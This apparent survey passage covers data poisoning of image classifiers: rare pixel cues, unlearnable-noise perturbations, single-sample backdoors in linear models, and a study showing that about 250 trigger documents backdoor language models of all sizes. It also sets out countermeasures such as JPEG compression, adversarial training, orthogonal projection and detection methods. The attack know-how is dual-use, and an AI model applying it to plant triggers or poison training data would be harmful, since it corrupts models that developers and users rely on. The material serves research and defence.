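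For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of marked pictures increased from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both target classes tried. A single marked picture was sometimes enough. Clean accuracy barely changed across all patterns and numbers of marked pictures, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST.

Causing wrong answers required altering more training pictures than shifting the predicted probabilities did. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test pictures from other classes, accuracy fell more clearly once 10 to 100 training pictures had it, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. The strongest pattern also lowered accuracy in networks trained without it, so part of the drop came from the noise itself.

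A rare cue can also reveal what was in the training set. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for anyone pictured against pink.

To test natural cues, they used NICO++, a collection of 55,838 pictures labeled with both the object and its context, such as autumn, grass or water. In each trial, they removed one context from the training set, then put back a few pictures of it that all showed the same class. If the only autumn pictures in the training set show airplanes, a network might classify a bear in autumn as an airplane. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on this data and counted how many test pictures of other classes in that context the network misclassified as the chosen class.

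Altering ten images, under 0.02% of the collection, had a statistically significant effect in five of nine trials and no detectable effect in the other four. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 trials, so five in nine is hard to attribute to chance, but a statistically significant effect can still be small.

### Why the effect jumps at zero

Even three marked pictures among 50,000 can noticeably affect a model. Yang and colleagues analysed a linear regression model and found that the effect rises abruptly as soon as the share of marked pictures is above zero, if the cue is strong compared with the natural variation in the same feature.

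A simplified calculation shows where the jump comes from. Hold the rest of the model fixed and let training choose only the weight $w$ of the cue. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the training pictures has a cue of strength $s$, and the same feature varies naturally with variance $\sigma^2$ in all pictures. Without the cue, the model's predictions for the marked pictures fall short of their labels by $r$ on average. The weight with the smallest squared error is

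$$w = \frac{\rho s r}{\rho s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Adding the cue to a test picture then changes the prediction by

$$ws = r \cdot \frac{\rho s^2}{\rho s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If the feature never varies naturally, $\sigma^2$ is 0 and the fraction is 1 for any $\rho$ above zero, so one marked picture has the same effect as a thousand. With a little natural variation, the fraction rises steeply with $\rho$ but no longer jumps straight to 1. The table uses $s = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$ and gives the effect as a percentage of $r$.

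| Marked pictures out of 50,000 | Effect of the cue | Effect with a weight decay of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 2% |
| 3 | 38% | 5% |
| 10 | 67% | 15% |
| 100 | 95% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

Weight decay and random noise added to the training pictures both add a constant to the denominator. The constant has a large effect when $\rho s^2$ is 0.0002, but very little for a feature of similar strength that occurs in every picture. Both methods can therefore suppress a rare cue while leaving the object's weight almost unchanged, but they offer little protection against a cue that appears in every picture of a class.

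In deep networks trained on Fashion, a suitable amount of either weight decay or noise lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on marked test pictures, with little loss of clean accuracy. Neither fully stopped the networks from learning the cue.

### Which pictures have the cue

The shortfall $r$ matters as much as the number of marked pictures. If a model already predicts their labels well from the objects, the cue can barely improve its predictions.

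Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found a similar effect in a deep network. They trained a ResNet-20 on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded its error on each picture early in training, as a measure of difficulty. They then drew a line through the middle of each of 100 pictures from one class, or 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. One version of the experiment used the easiest 100 pictures, and the other used the hardest 100.

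At test time, they drew the line on every picture of a second class. The network trained with the line on hard pictures assigned nearly all of these to the first class, while the network trained with the line on easy pictures assigned almost none of them to it, even when the line covered a larger area. This second network relied on the line early in training but later stopped. Networks trained on images with autoregressive patterns did the opposite, beginning to learn the objects and then switching to the cue.

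Mulchandani and Kim found the same contrast in photographs of faces. They trained a gender classifier on data in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, and it did badly on women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the pictures of men with glasses from the training data greatly improved its accuracy on these women. Removing the easiest of those pictures first did not help, even when up to 97% of them were removed.

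An attacker who can train a network on similar data could alter fewer pictures by marking the ones that are hardest for it to learn. Changing a picture's label has a similar effect, because it makes any picture hard to learn.

### A single example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, proved that one added example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear regression and linear classification. The attacker does not need to see the training data. The proof does require several other things:

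- The attacker picks a direction in the data, such as the brightness of one pixel, and knows the mean and variance of the ordinary data's total magnitude along it.
- The attacker knows how many ordinary examples there are.
- The poisoned example can be as strong as necessary, and the attacker chooses its label.
- For regression, the labels and the model's outputs stay within known limits.

The simplest case is a direction that ordinary data never uses, such as a pixel that is black in every picture. If the attacker wants the model to predict at least $1-\varphi$ for the poisoned example, whose label is 1, the example's strength $\eta$ must satisfy

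$$\eta > \frac{\sqrt{\varphi(1-\varphi)}}{\varphi\sqrt{C}}$$

$C$ sets how much fitting the data matters relative to keeping the weights small. With $C = 1$, a prediction of at least 0.9 requires a strength above 3. The number of ordinary examples does not appear in the formula, so adding more of them would not weaken the poison's effect. The backdoored model also makes exactly the same predictions on ordinary data as a model trained without the poison.

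If ordinary data varies along the chosen direction, the required poison strength depends on the data's total magnitude along that direction across the training set, so a larger dataset can require a stronger poison. Peinemann and colleagues therefore chose the direction with the least variation when they tested the attack on real data. Adding one example to the training set made each of two classifiers, one for spam and one for phishing, give the attacker's label to every test example with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 82.9% to 81.8% for spam and from 92.5% to 92.4% for phishing.

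The assumption about strength is hard to meet with pictures because pixel values have a maximum. In the simplified calculation, the number of marked pictures and the strength of the cue appear together as $\rho s^2$, so one picture can replace 100 only if its cue is ten times as strong. A pixel that already changes from black to white cannot get stronger, but a pattern can cover more pixels. Random values between 0 and 1 on all 784 pixels of an MNIST picture give an $s^2$ of about 261, compared with 1 for one white pixel. This may be why Yang and colleagues' strongest noise pattern needed so few pictures.

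Peinemann and colleagues suggest that a single example could plant a backdoor in any machine-learning model, but they have proved this only for linear models. Their poisoned example also lies entirely along the direction chosen as the backdoor's trigger. In an image dataset, such an example would be a picture of the cue with no object in it, which someone checking the data could easily spot.

Large language models can also learn a trigger from very few examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the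 smallest. The documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so these results show how many examples a model needs to learn a cue, but not how many would make it ignore everything else. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

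### What an incomplete cue leaves to learn

To replace the object, a cue has to leave the network with little reason to learn anything else. Take two equally large classes, A and B, and put the cue on a fraction $q$ of the pictures in A. The rule "cue means A, no cue means B" is right for every picture in B and for the marked pictures in A, so its training accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1-q}{2}$$

For the earlier set of 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, with the blue square on some of the cats, this gives:

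| Share of cats with the square | Accuracy of the cue-only rule | Cats it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 10 |
| 90% | 95% | 100 |
| 50% | 75% | 500 |
| 10% | 55% | 900 |

When 90% of the cats are marked, the cue-only rule still gets 5% of the pictures wrong. The network can reduce this error only by using the animals' appearance or memorising individual pictures. Gradient starvation doesn't prevent this, because the 100 unmarked cats still have a high loss and produce strong corrections.

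A model can realistically memorise ten unmarked cats, but it is less likely to do so as their number grows. The size of the dataset therefore matters as well as $q$. If the square is on 99% of the cats in a set of two million pictures, 10,000 cats remain unmarked, ten times as many cats as the original set contained.

If every class has its own cue, the unmarked pictures come from all the classes. With ten classes and cues on 90% of the pictures, a network that guesses at random on the rest is wrong on 9% of the training set. In CIFAR-10, the 5,000 pictures without a cue would be enough to train a fairly good classifier on their own.

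### Mixing clean and perturbed pictures

In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such mixtures with faint noise. For each share of perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, they trained one ResNet-18 on only the clean pictures and another on the full mixture. The table shows accuracy on clean test pictures for error-minimising noise, Yu and colleagues' synthetic block patterns, and FUSE, a newer noise designed to survive blurring.

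| Share of pictures perturbed | Clean pictures alone | With error-minimising noise | With block patterns | With FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.01% | 95.29% | 95.70% | 94.79% |
| 50% | 92.42% | 92.87% | 92.91% | 92.28% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 87.23% | 86.29% | 84.66% |
| 90% | 82.64% | 85.21% | 85.73% | 82.93% |
| 100% | – | 16.42% | 13.54% | 9.41% |

Almost all of the drop in accuracy comes from perturbing the last tenth of the pictures. Perturbing 90% of them left accuracy at 83% to 86%, while perturbing all of them reduced it to between 9% and 16%. Up to 90%, the perturbed pictures neither helped nor hurt accuracy much. An owner who perturbs some pictures can keep a network from learning much from them, but does not stop it from learning from everyone else's.

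Autoregressive patterns did more harm. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* reports that when only 5% of the pictures were clean, a network trained on those alone reached about 75% accuracy, and adding the perturbed pictures lowered accuracy by about 9%. A developer would do better to discard the perturbed pictures, but a network trained with them included still recognises most objects.

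Pretrained networks learned more from the perturbed images. Li and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with 90% of the CIFAR-10 images perturbed. Fine-tuning on only the clean 10% gave 67.57% accuracy. Adding the perturbed images raised this to between 71.88% and 82.97%, depending on the noise, so the network learned something useful from images that were supposed to be unlearnable.

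Sandoval-Segura and colleagues estimate that making a dataset unlearnable requires perturbing a large part of the training set, for example more than 50%. This is a low estimate for noise spread evenly over all classes, given that Cai and colleagues' networks still reached 92% to 93% accuracy when half the pictures were perturbed.

### An attack designed for mixtures

Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tried to lower the share an attacker needs. They suspect that the usual approach contradicts itself when some data is clean: training lowers the loss on ordinary pictures, while the attacker wants a high loss on the same kind of pictures. Their method gives the attacker a different target:

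1. Give the pictures that the attacker controls random wrong labels, and train a network on them together with some clean pictures. This produces a bad "destination" network.
2. Train a second network on the same clean pictures and the attacker's pictures, this time with correct labels and faint perturbations.
3. Adjust the perturbations so that the second network's parameters move towards those of the destination network.

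The attacker publishes only the perturbed pictures, with their correct labels. In the main tests, each colour value could change by up to 25/255, about three times the usual limit. The table compares the method with seven existing ones on CIFAR-10, where a network trained only on clean data reached 94.1% accuracy.

| Share of pictures perturbed | Seven existing methods | Yu and Sakuma's method |
|---|---|---|
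| 40% | 91.9–93.5% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 90.1–94.1% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 86.4–93.8% | 60.2% |
| 100% | 8.2–21.8% | 19.4% |

With 20% of the images perturbed, their method still left accuracy at 88.4%, so they recommend perturbing at least 40%. The method also needed a perturbation larger than the usual limit of 8/255, at which accuracy was 90.9% even with 80% of the images perturbed.

This is a large improvement on earlier methods, and a developer who unknowingly used the data would end up with a much worse model. But even at 80%, the network classified six in ten ordinary pictures correctly, compared with one in ten for guessing, so the perturbations had damaged its use of the objects without replacing it.

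### Covering one class completely

The share of the dataset that is altered can be misleading, because the effect also depends on how the altered images are distributed across classes. When Cai and colleagues perturbed only the bird class in CIFAR-10, which is 10% of the training set, accuracy on unaltered bird images fell to nearly 0%, while the other classes were largely unaffected. Perturbing 90% of the whole dataset had left average accuracy at 83% to 86%.

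In the bird experiment, $q$ was 100% for the bird class. The network had no clean pictures of birds to learn from, so the absence of the noise became evidence that a picture was not a bird. When 90% of the pictures in every class contain the noise, each class still has 500 clean ones.

*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) also mixed clean and unlearnable classes, using photographs of pets, and found that the unlearnable classes contributed almost nothing to training. An attacker who wants to make one class unlearnable must therefore alter all of its pictures, but can leave the rest of the dataset unchanged.

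### Who could alter that many pictures

Almost anyone who posts pictures online could supply the ten or so needed for a weak cue, and an attacker who bought expired domains could have supplied 40,000. The number of images is therefore seldom the main obstacle. Anthropic makes a similar point about text, saying that attackers mostly struggle to get their material into the training data. Someone who poisons pictures for a classifier also has to get them into the right class, and may not know how the developer will filter or label them.

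A regular contributor to a shared dataset could realistically alter 100 carefully chosen pictures, or 0.2% of CIFAR-10. Contributors don't need access to other people's pictures to find hard ones, since they can photograph a dog in poor light or from an odd angle. Poisoning 20%, as Wenger and colleagues did, would probably take the dataset's publisher or a company that labels a large part of it.

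Control over a whole class is most plausible when the class is small or comes from one source, such as a single hospital that might supply every scan of a rare disease. In face recognition, each person can be a class, but people who perturb all their own photographs may not control every image in their class, because friends may post unaltered pictures of them and older photographs may already be in someone's collection. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add that people cannot change pictures they have already published, but a scraper can try new methods on them later.

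The publisher of a dataset can perturb all of it. *Unlearnable Clusters* gives the example of a social media company that protects everything its users post. Even then, the protection depends on the scraper having no other source. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) notes that in practice an attacker can often contaminate only a fraction of the training data.

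Yu and Sakuma consider their 40% requirement realistic because a scraper could get below it only by collecting more than three clean pictures for every two perturbed ones, which they think would be impractical. That may be true for someone copying a single large, specialised dataset. It is much less likely to be true for common objects, or for an individual whose 200 photographs end up in a collection of millions.

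Larger datasets make this kind of protection even harder. Training on only 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 pictures, gave about 75% accuracy. If 1% of a collection of 100 million pictures were clean, a million usable pictures would remain.

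## What removes the cue or exposes it

An attacker who alters every picture of a class still needs the cue to survive the developer's processing of the pictures before and during training. Developers take many of these processing steps routinely, even when they don't suspect tampering. Each step weakens some kinds of cue and leaves others almost intact.

### Processing the pictures

Alberti and colleagues thought that their own attack would be easy to stop. An altered pixel resembles "pepper noise", isolated dark specks that a median filter can delete. The filter replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Suppose the blue values around the altered pixel are

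$$\begin{matrix}118 & 120 & 121\\ 119 & 0 & 122\\ 120 & 121 & 119\end{matrix}$$

If the altered pixel is 0 and its eight neighbours are 120, a median filter replaces the 0 with 120 and removes the cue completely. Smoothing, which Alberti and colleagues also suggested, replaces the 0 with the average of the nine values, about 107. That leaves a shallower dip spread over nine pixels, in the same place in every airplane picture, and a network might still learn it. They also expected average pooling, a step inside some networks that averages neighbouring values, to remove the cue, but averaging would only weaken it. They measured none of these effects. High resolution is not a reliable defence either, since one well-chosen pixel was enough on ImageNet.

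Alberti and colleagues warned that JPEG compression could remove their pixel too. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on attacks against trained networks, describes how JPEG works:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Lower the resolution of the colour channels.
3. Split each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and express each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to rapidly varying.
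4. Divide the amplitude of each wave by a constant and round to the nearest whole number.

The rounding destroys faint noise. If random noise shifts every brightness value in a block by 6 out of 255, it typically changes each of the 64 amplitudes by about 6. A wave that was absent from the original then has an amplitude of about 6, which a divisor of 40 reduces to 0.15, and this rounds to 0. Turning a pixel from black to white changes some amplitudes by up to 61, and 61/40 rounds to 2, so removing that change takes stronger compression. A uniform shift of 6 across a block also survives better than random noise, because it adds 48 to only one amplitude, that of the flat pattern.

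*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025), a study of poisoned pictures for image generators, supports this explanation. The noise values had two peaks before compression but formed a single bell-shaped curve after strong compression, as random rounding errors would.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of processing on unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. They put the accuracy of networks trained on clean data at 80% to 90%. The table shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18.

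| Processing | Error-minimising noise | Error-maximising noise | Block patterns | Autoregressive patterns | One pixel | Class-specific blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 31.41% | 22.73% | 11.68% | 25.32% | 25.48% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 89.09% | 20.99% | 67.83% | 38.87% | 27.33% | 22.89% |
| JPEG compression | 78.91% | 81.32% | 79.50% | 81.33% | 80.87% | 43.31% |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 82.07% | 86.33% | 84.58% | 87.16% | 61.47% | 34.18% |
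| Random transformation designed against blur | 19.49% | 78.24% | 24.68% | 33.67% | 79.09% | 72.02% |

The greyscale and JPEG defences come from image shortcut squeezing, a 2023 method. JPEG compression worked on every cue in the table except class-specific blur. There the cue is which fine detail is missing, and compression cannot restore that detail. Greyscale conversion removed error-minimising noise almost completely, which suggests that this noise relies on differences between the colour channels. Greyscale conversion barely helped against the single pixel, because a red pixel becomes a grey one of fixed brightness in the same position.

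Compression also damages the intended signal. In a 2026 study of pretrained networks, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on compressed pictures. As they lowered the JPEG quality setting from 90 to 10, accuracy fell from 82.64% to 73.95% after training on the original pictures and rose from 55.47% to 71.00% after training on block patterns. The gap shrank from 27 percentage points to three.

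### Changing how the network trains

A developer can also alter the pictures differently each time the network trains on them. Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotations, shifts and colour changes. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels.

Adversarial training is a more deliberate variation. The program searches for the small change $\eta_i$ to each training picture $x'_i$ that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed picture:

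$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x'_i+\eta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This looks like the formula for error-minimising noise, except that the inner problem is now a maximisation. Wu and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using pictures with error-minimising noise, with one altered pixel, and with both:

| Training method | One pixel | Error-minimising noise | Both | Original pictures |
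|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.56% | 19.58% | 16.67% | 94.01% |
| Mixup | 33.13% | 38.18% | 23.23% | 94.75% |
| Cutout | 61.68% | 25.83% | 24.38% | 94.77% |
| RandAugment | 71.18% | 51.66% | 39.62% | 94.91% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 79.70% | 36.26% | 33.85% | 94.86% |
| Adversarial training | 11.08% | 83.02% | 10.61% | 82.72% |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 44.86% | 85.06% | 46.23% | 85.50% |

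Adversarial training fully cancelled the effect of the faint noise but did nothing against the pixel. The noise changes no colour value by more than 8/255, so an adversarial change of the same size can undo it. A network that relied on the noise would do badly on the changed pictures, so training pushes it towards sturdier features, such as the animal's shape. The pixel's most altered colour value changes by 0.68 on average, more than 20 times the 8/255 limit, so adversarial changes leave the pixel almost intact. Adversarial training also makes the animal's fine textures less reliable, which may explain why accuracy with the pixel fell even lower than under standard training.

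Cutout, by contrast, works better against a single pixel than against a pattern that covers the whole picture. If its square covers a quarter of the picture, it hides a pixel near the centre about a quarter of the time. When the pixel is hidden, the network can match the label only by using the object or memorising the picture. A pattern that covers the whole picture stays visible in the uncovered three quarters. RandAugment moves the pixel and changes its colour, and either change makes the cue less consistent.

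An attacker can respond by altering more pixels. With two altered pixels per picture, accuracy under RandAugment fell from 71.18% to 46.45%, and with four it was 33.51%. Under Cutout, accuracy with four pixels was only 20.15%. Combining the pixel with faint noise worked against every method in the table, because each method left at least one of the two cues usable. JPEG compression removes either cue on its own, so it would be the obvious method to try on the combination, but Wu and colleagues did not test it.

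The pixel's resistance to adversarial training depends on how the developer limits the changes. Wu and colleagues also tried limiting the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. This limit lets the program concentrate the whole change on one pixel. By this measure, the one-pixel alteration has an average size of 1.07. Clean accuracy was 43.26% with a limit of 0.5, 50.29% with a limit of 1, and 73.70% with a limit of 2. The last figure is about the same as the 73.45% from the same training on original pictures, but both are about 20 points below the accuracy from standard training on those pictures.

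The type of limit may also explain why later papers disagree. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limited the change to each colour value and got 11.77% on one-pixel data, close to the first result of Wu's team. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report 40.28% on one-pixel data and 69.72% on error-minimising noise, which is close to what Wu's team got with an overall limit of 0.5.

### What adversarial training guarantees

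In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved that adversarial training limits the damage from small perturbations. They assumed that the poisoned data lie within an "∞-Wasserstein ball" around the original data. For a training set, this means that each poisoned picture can be paired with an original of the same class, with no pair more than a distance $\epsilon$ apart.

The main idea takes one line. If the original picture $x_i$ is within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned picture $x'_i$, then $x_i$ is one of the pictures that the inner maximisation considers. Its loss therefore cannot exceed the maximum:

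$$L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \ \le\ \max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'_i+\eta),\, y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training minimises the average of the right-hand side over the training set. Making this average small also makes the loss small on the original pictures, even though the developer never had access to them.

The guarantee requires correct labels and a limit at least as large as the attacker's perturbation, measured in the same way. A limit of 8/255 covers typical faint noise but not a recoloured pixel. A developer who doesn't know the size of the perturbation has to guess, and setting the limit too high lowers accuracy. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that training will reach a low value. In 2022, researchers designed *robust* error-minimising noise to keep its effect under adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reached only 59.12% accuracy when training on data with this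 noise, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% after adjusting the training settings.

### Orthogonal projection

If a cue corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of pixel values, a developer can find that direction and delete it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call this orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned pictures. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows, one per colour value, and ten columns, one per class.
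2. Write $W$ as a product $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span the same directions as the columns of $W$.
3. Remove those directions from every picture $x$ by computing $x_r = x - QQ^{T}x$.
4. Train an ordinary network on the results.

In a toy example, a picture has two pixel values, $x = (1.0, 0.5)$, and the pattern lies along the direction $q = (0.6, 0.8)$. The picture's component along $q$ is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, and subtracting $1.0 \times q$ leaves (0.4, −0.3). If an attacker adds $0.1 \times q$, the picture becomes (1.06, 0.58) and its component along $q$ becomes 1.1. Subtracting $1.1 \times q$ again leaves (0.4, −0.3). The subtraction removes any amount of the pattern, so the developer doesn't need to know how much the attacker added.

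| CIFAR-10 training pictures | Standard training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| One pixel per class | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Block patterns | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| Error-maximising noise | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
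| Autoregressive patterns | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| One pixel and error-minimising noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

The method worked best when all the pictures in a class shared a pattern, and it used a fraction of the computation that adversarial training needs. It failed on autoregressive patterns, which a linear classifier cannot separate. It also failed on error-maximising noise. A linear classifier can separate those perturbations in isolation, but the developer has only the perturbed pictures, and the classifier didn't recover the cue from them. Training it for longer often made the results worse.

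Projection removes one direction per class. Losing 10 of 3,072 directions matters little, but a dataset with 1,000 classes and images of the same size would lose nearly a third of them. The method is also unlikely to remove a cue such as a tennis ball, because its position and appearance vary and it therefore has no single direction in pixel space.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Fine-tuning a pretrained network gives some protection from faint noise, even if the developer never looks for the noise. In tests by Li and colleagues, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% clean accuracy when fine-tuned on images with error-minimising noise, compared with 84.10% when fine-tuned on the original images. A network trained from scratch on the noisy images reached only 16.42%. Accuracy on the poisoned data declined steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random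 ones.

The early layers contribute most of this protection. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the researchers kept some layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed during fine-tuning. With autoregressive patterns, fixing the first two of its four blocks gave 79.27% accuracy, while fixing the last two gave 12.41%. They measured how strongly a perturbation $\delta$ changes the features $\Phi$ at a given depth:

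$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

This ratio grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data, but stayed small in every layer of pretrained networks with fixed early layers. The researchers attribute the small ratio in pretrained networks to their early filters, which respond mostly to the broad, smooth structures of natural photographs, while the noise is mostly finer variation.

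Attackers can design noise specifically for pretrained networks. Li and colleagues' method gives each class a pattern. It adds the pattern for "ship", for example, to pictures of other classes and adjusts it until a pretrained network classifies them as "ship". It starts with classes that the network easily confuses and ends with those it treats as least alike. This noise reduced the fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy only to 27.48%, but quality 10 raised it to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for original pictures compressed at the same quality. Orthogonal projection might also work because the patterns are class-wise, but the main comparison does not include it.

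Wang, Ni and colleagues instead designed noise that affects the early layers much as natural image content does. On an ImageNet-pretrained network with fixed early layers, it lowered clean accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for error-minimising noise. When they pretrained a network to strengthen the filtering in its early layers, accuracy with their noise rose to as much as 55.29%.

Pretraining offers no comparable protection when the cue is an object or a setting. Wenger and colleagues pretrained their ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it still learned to use jeans and chairs as triggers. CLIP, which was trained on far more data, responded to the carton watermark. This would be expected if pretrained layers work by filtering out whatever looks unlike a photograph, because jeans and grass are common in photographs.

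### Testing on pictures from elsewhere

A developer can't use any of these measures to find out whether there was a cue. The simplest way to find out whether a cue has replaced the intended signal is to test the model on pictures someone else collected from other sources and count the errors for each class.

This doesn't take many pictures. If a sound model recognises 90% of dogs, its score on 50 new dog pictures will typically vary by about four percentage points through chance. A score of 15% would be far too low to explain by chance, but 85% would not, so detecting a cue that has only partly replaced the signal requires a larger test.

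Testing on newly collected pictures works for a pixel, a faint pattern or a tennis ball, and the developer doesn't need to know which to look for. But it cannot reveal a backdoor, since the new pictures lack the trigger. It also misses a cue that both collections share. For example, two sets of horse photographs from Flickr could both contain copyright marks. A low score doesn't identify the cause, because accuracy often drops between unpoisoned collections as well.

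### Looking for the cue itself

Simple statistics can reveal a fixed cue. If every picture of a class has the same colour at the same position, the variance there is zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance across thousands of photographs. For CIFAR-10, a program only has to check 3,072 values in each of ten classes.

Averaging the pictures in a class can reveal a faint pattern that they share. In CIFAR-10, a colour value on a 0-to-1 scale typically varies between pictures by about 0.25. Averaging the 5,000 pictures of a class reduces this variation to about 0.0035, while a shared pattern of 8/255 stays at 0.031, about nine times as large. The average of many photographs is also smooth, so a pattern that changes sharply from pixel to pixel stands out. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the average picture of a class can make such a pattern visible. The weights of their linear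 classifier also showed which pixel One-Pixel Shortcut had altered.

These statistics are much less useful when each picture has its own pattern or when the attacker marked only a few. If 50 of 5,000 dog pictures have a white pixel in one corner, neither the average nor the variance changes much. Objects that vary in position and appearance blur into the average.

A developer can also inspect the trained model with attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to the decision. Alberti and colleagues note that such a map could reveal their pixel, but someone would have to check several examples from every class. If the attacker placed the pixel in the middle of the object, the map would highlight the object and look normal.

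Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a network a million pictures of random noise instead of photographs, sorted them by the network's answers, and averaged the pictures in each group. If a bright mark in the top right corner makes the network more likely to answer "cat", the noise pictures it labels "cat" will be slightly brighter there on average. To test the method, they put a small H-shaped patch on half of the bird pictures in CIFAR-10 and labelled those pictures "cat". The network performed normally on clean pictures, but the averages revealed the patch. The method also worked for two different patches on handwritten digits.

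This method requires only the network's predictions, and processing a million small images took a few minutes on one graphics processor. But it works less well with many classes. When Borji and Lin gave noise images to a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the network assigned none to 564 of the classes, which left nothing to average for them. The patches also had a fixed position, whereas a hat or a traffic cone can appear in different parts of an image. Automated detectors are not reliable for such objects either, since the four that Wenger and colleagues tried missed most of their object triggers.

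A developer who suspects a particular cue can test it most directly by swapping it between pictures. For the tennis ball, the developer removes it from dog pictures and adds it to cat pictures. If the model no longer labels the dogs correctly and labels the cats as dogs, the ball has replaced the intended signal. If it still labels the dogs correctly but also labels the cats as dogs, the ball works as a backdoor. If neither label changes, the model probably doesn't use the ball.

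The test can mislead if the editing is clumsy. A grey rectangle over the ball may change the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the ball, so the developer should cover an equally large area elsewhere for comparison. A dog picture without the ball may also still have the grass that usually accompanies it. The developer can only use this method to test cues that someone has already thought of.

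### Published pictures cannot change

All these countermeasures are a particular problem for people who perturb their photographs to keep them out of a training set. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that users perturb a picture once, before publishing it, and that the perturbation must then mislead every model anyone trains on it later. They studied two tools for protecting photographs from face recognition: LowKey and Fawkes, the second of which had more than 500,000 downloads. A company that has scraped the protected photographs can wait for better training methods and then use its old copies, without having to break the protection itself.

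Designers of newer perturbations say theirs withstand the known countermeasures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine a faint pattern with a slight shift in overall colour that differs between classes. JPEG compression removes much of the pattern but largely preserves each block's average colour, and accuracy after compression was only 28.88%. The most effective of the seven existing defences, reconstruction by a diffusion model, raised accuracy to 57.49%.

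But they also tried combining two steps, first giving each picture's colour channels a standard average and spread, which removes a uniform colour shift, and then applying JPEG compression. This raised accuracy to 67.97%. The owner's protection would therefore have been much weaker against a scraper who used both steps, which take little compute and already existed when the paper appeared.

Even a new perturbation that withstood every known countermeasure would not protect photographs already online. Scrapers can now use JPEG compression, greyscale conversion, adversarial training and pretrained networks against the error-minimising noise in pictures published in 2021. A scraper with some clean pictures can also retrain the model's final layer.

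Some perturbations can still be useful despite this argument. A scraper must find a method that suits the perturbation, and many of these methods reduce accuracy. If most of the collection is unprotected, the scraper may find it easier to discard the protected pictures than to clean them. An owner who mainly wants to discourage scraping for the next year or two could benefit. But the objection is hard to answer for someone who wants to stay out of face recognition systems permanently, because a single effective method found later is enough to expose the old photographs.

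A saboteur can't update a published dataset either, but has less need to. If a company trains a model on the data and deploys it this year, a defence invented next year won't repair that model unless someone applies it or trains a replacement.
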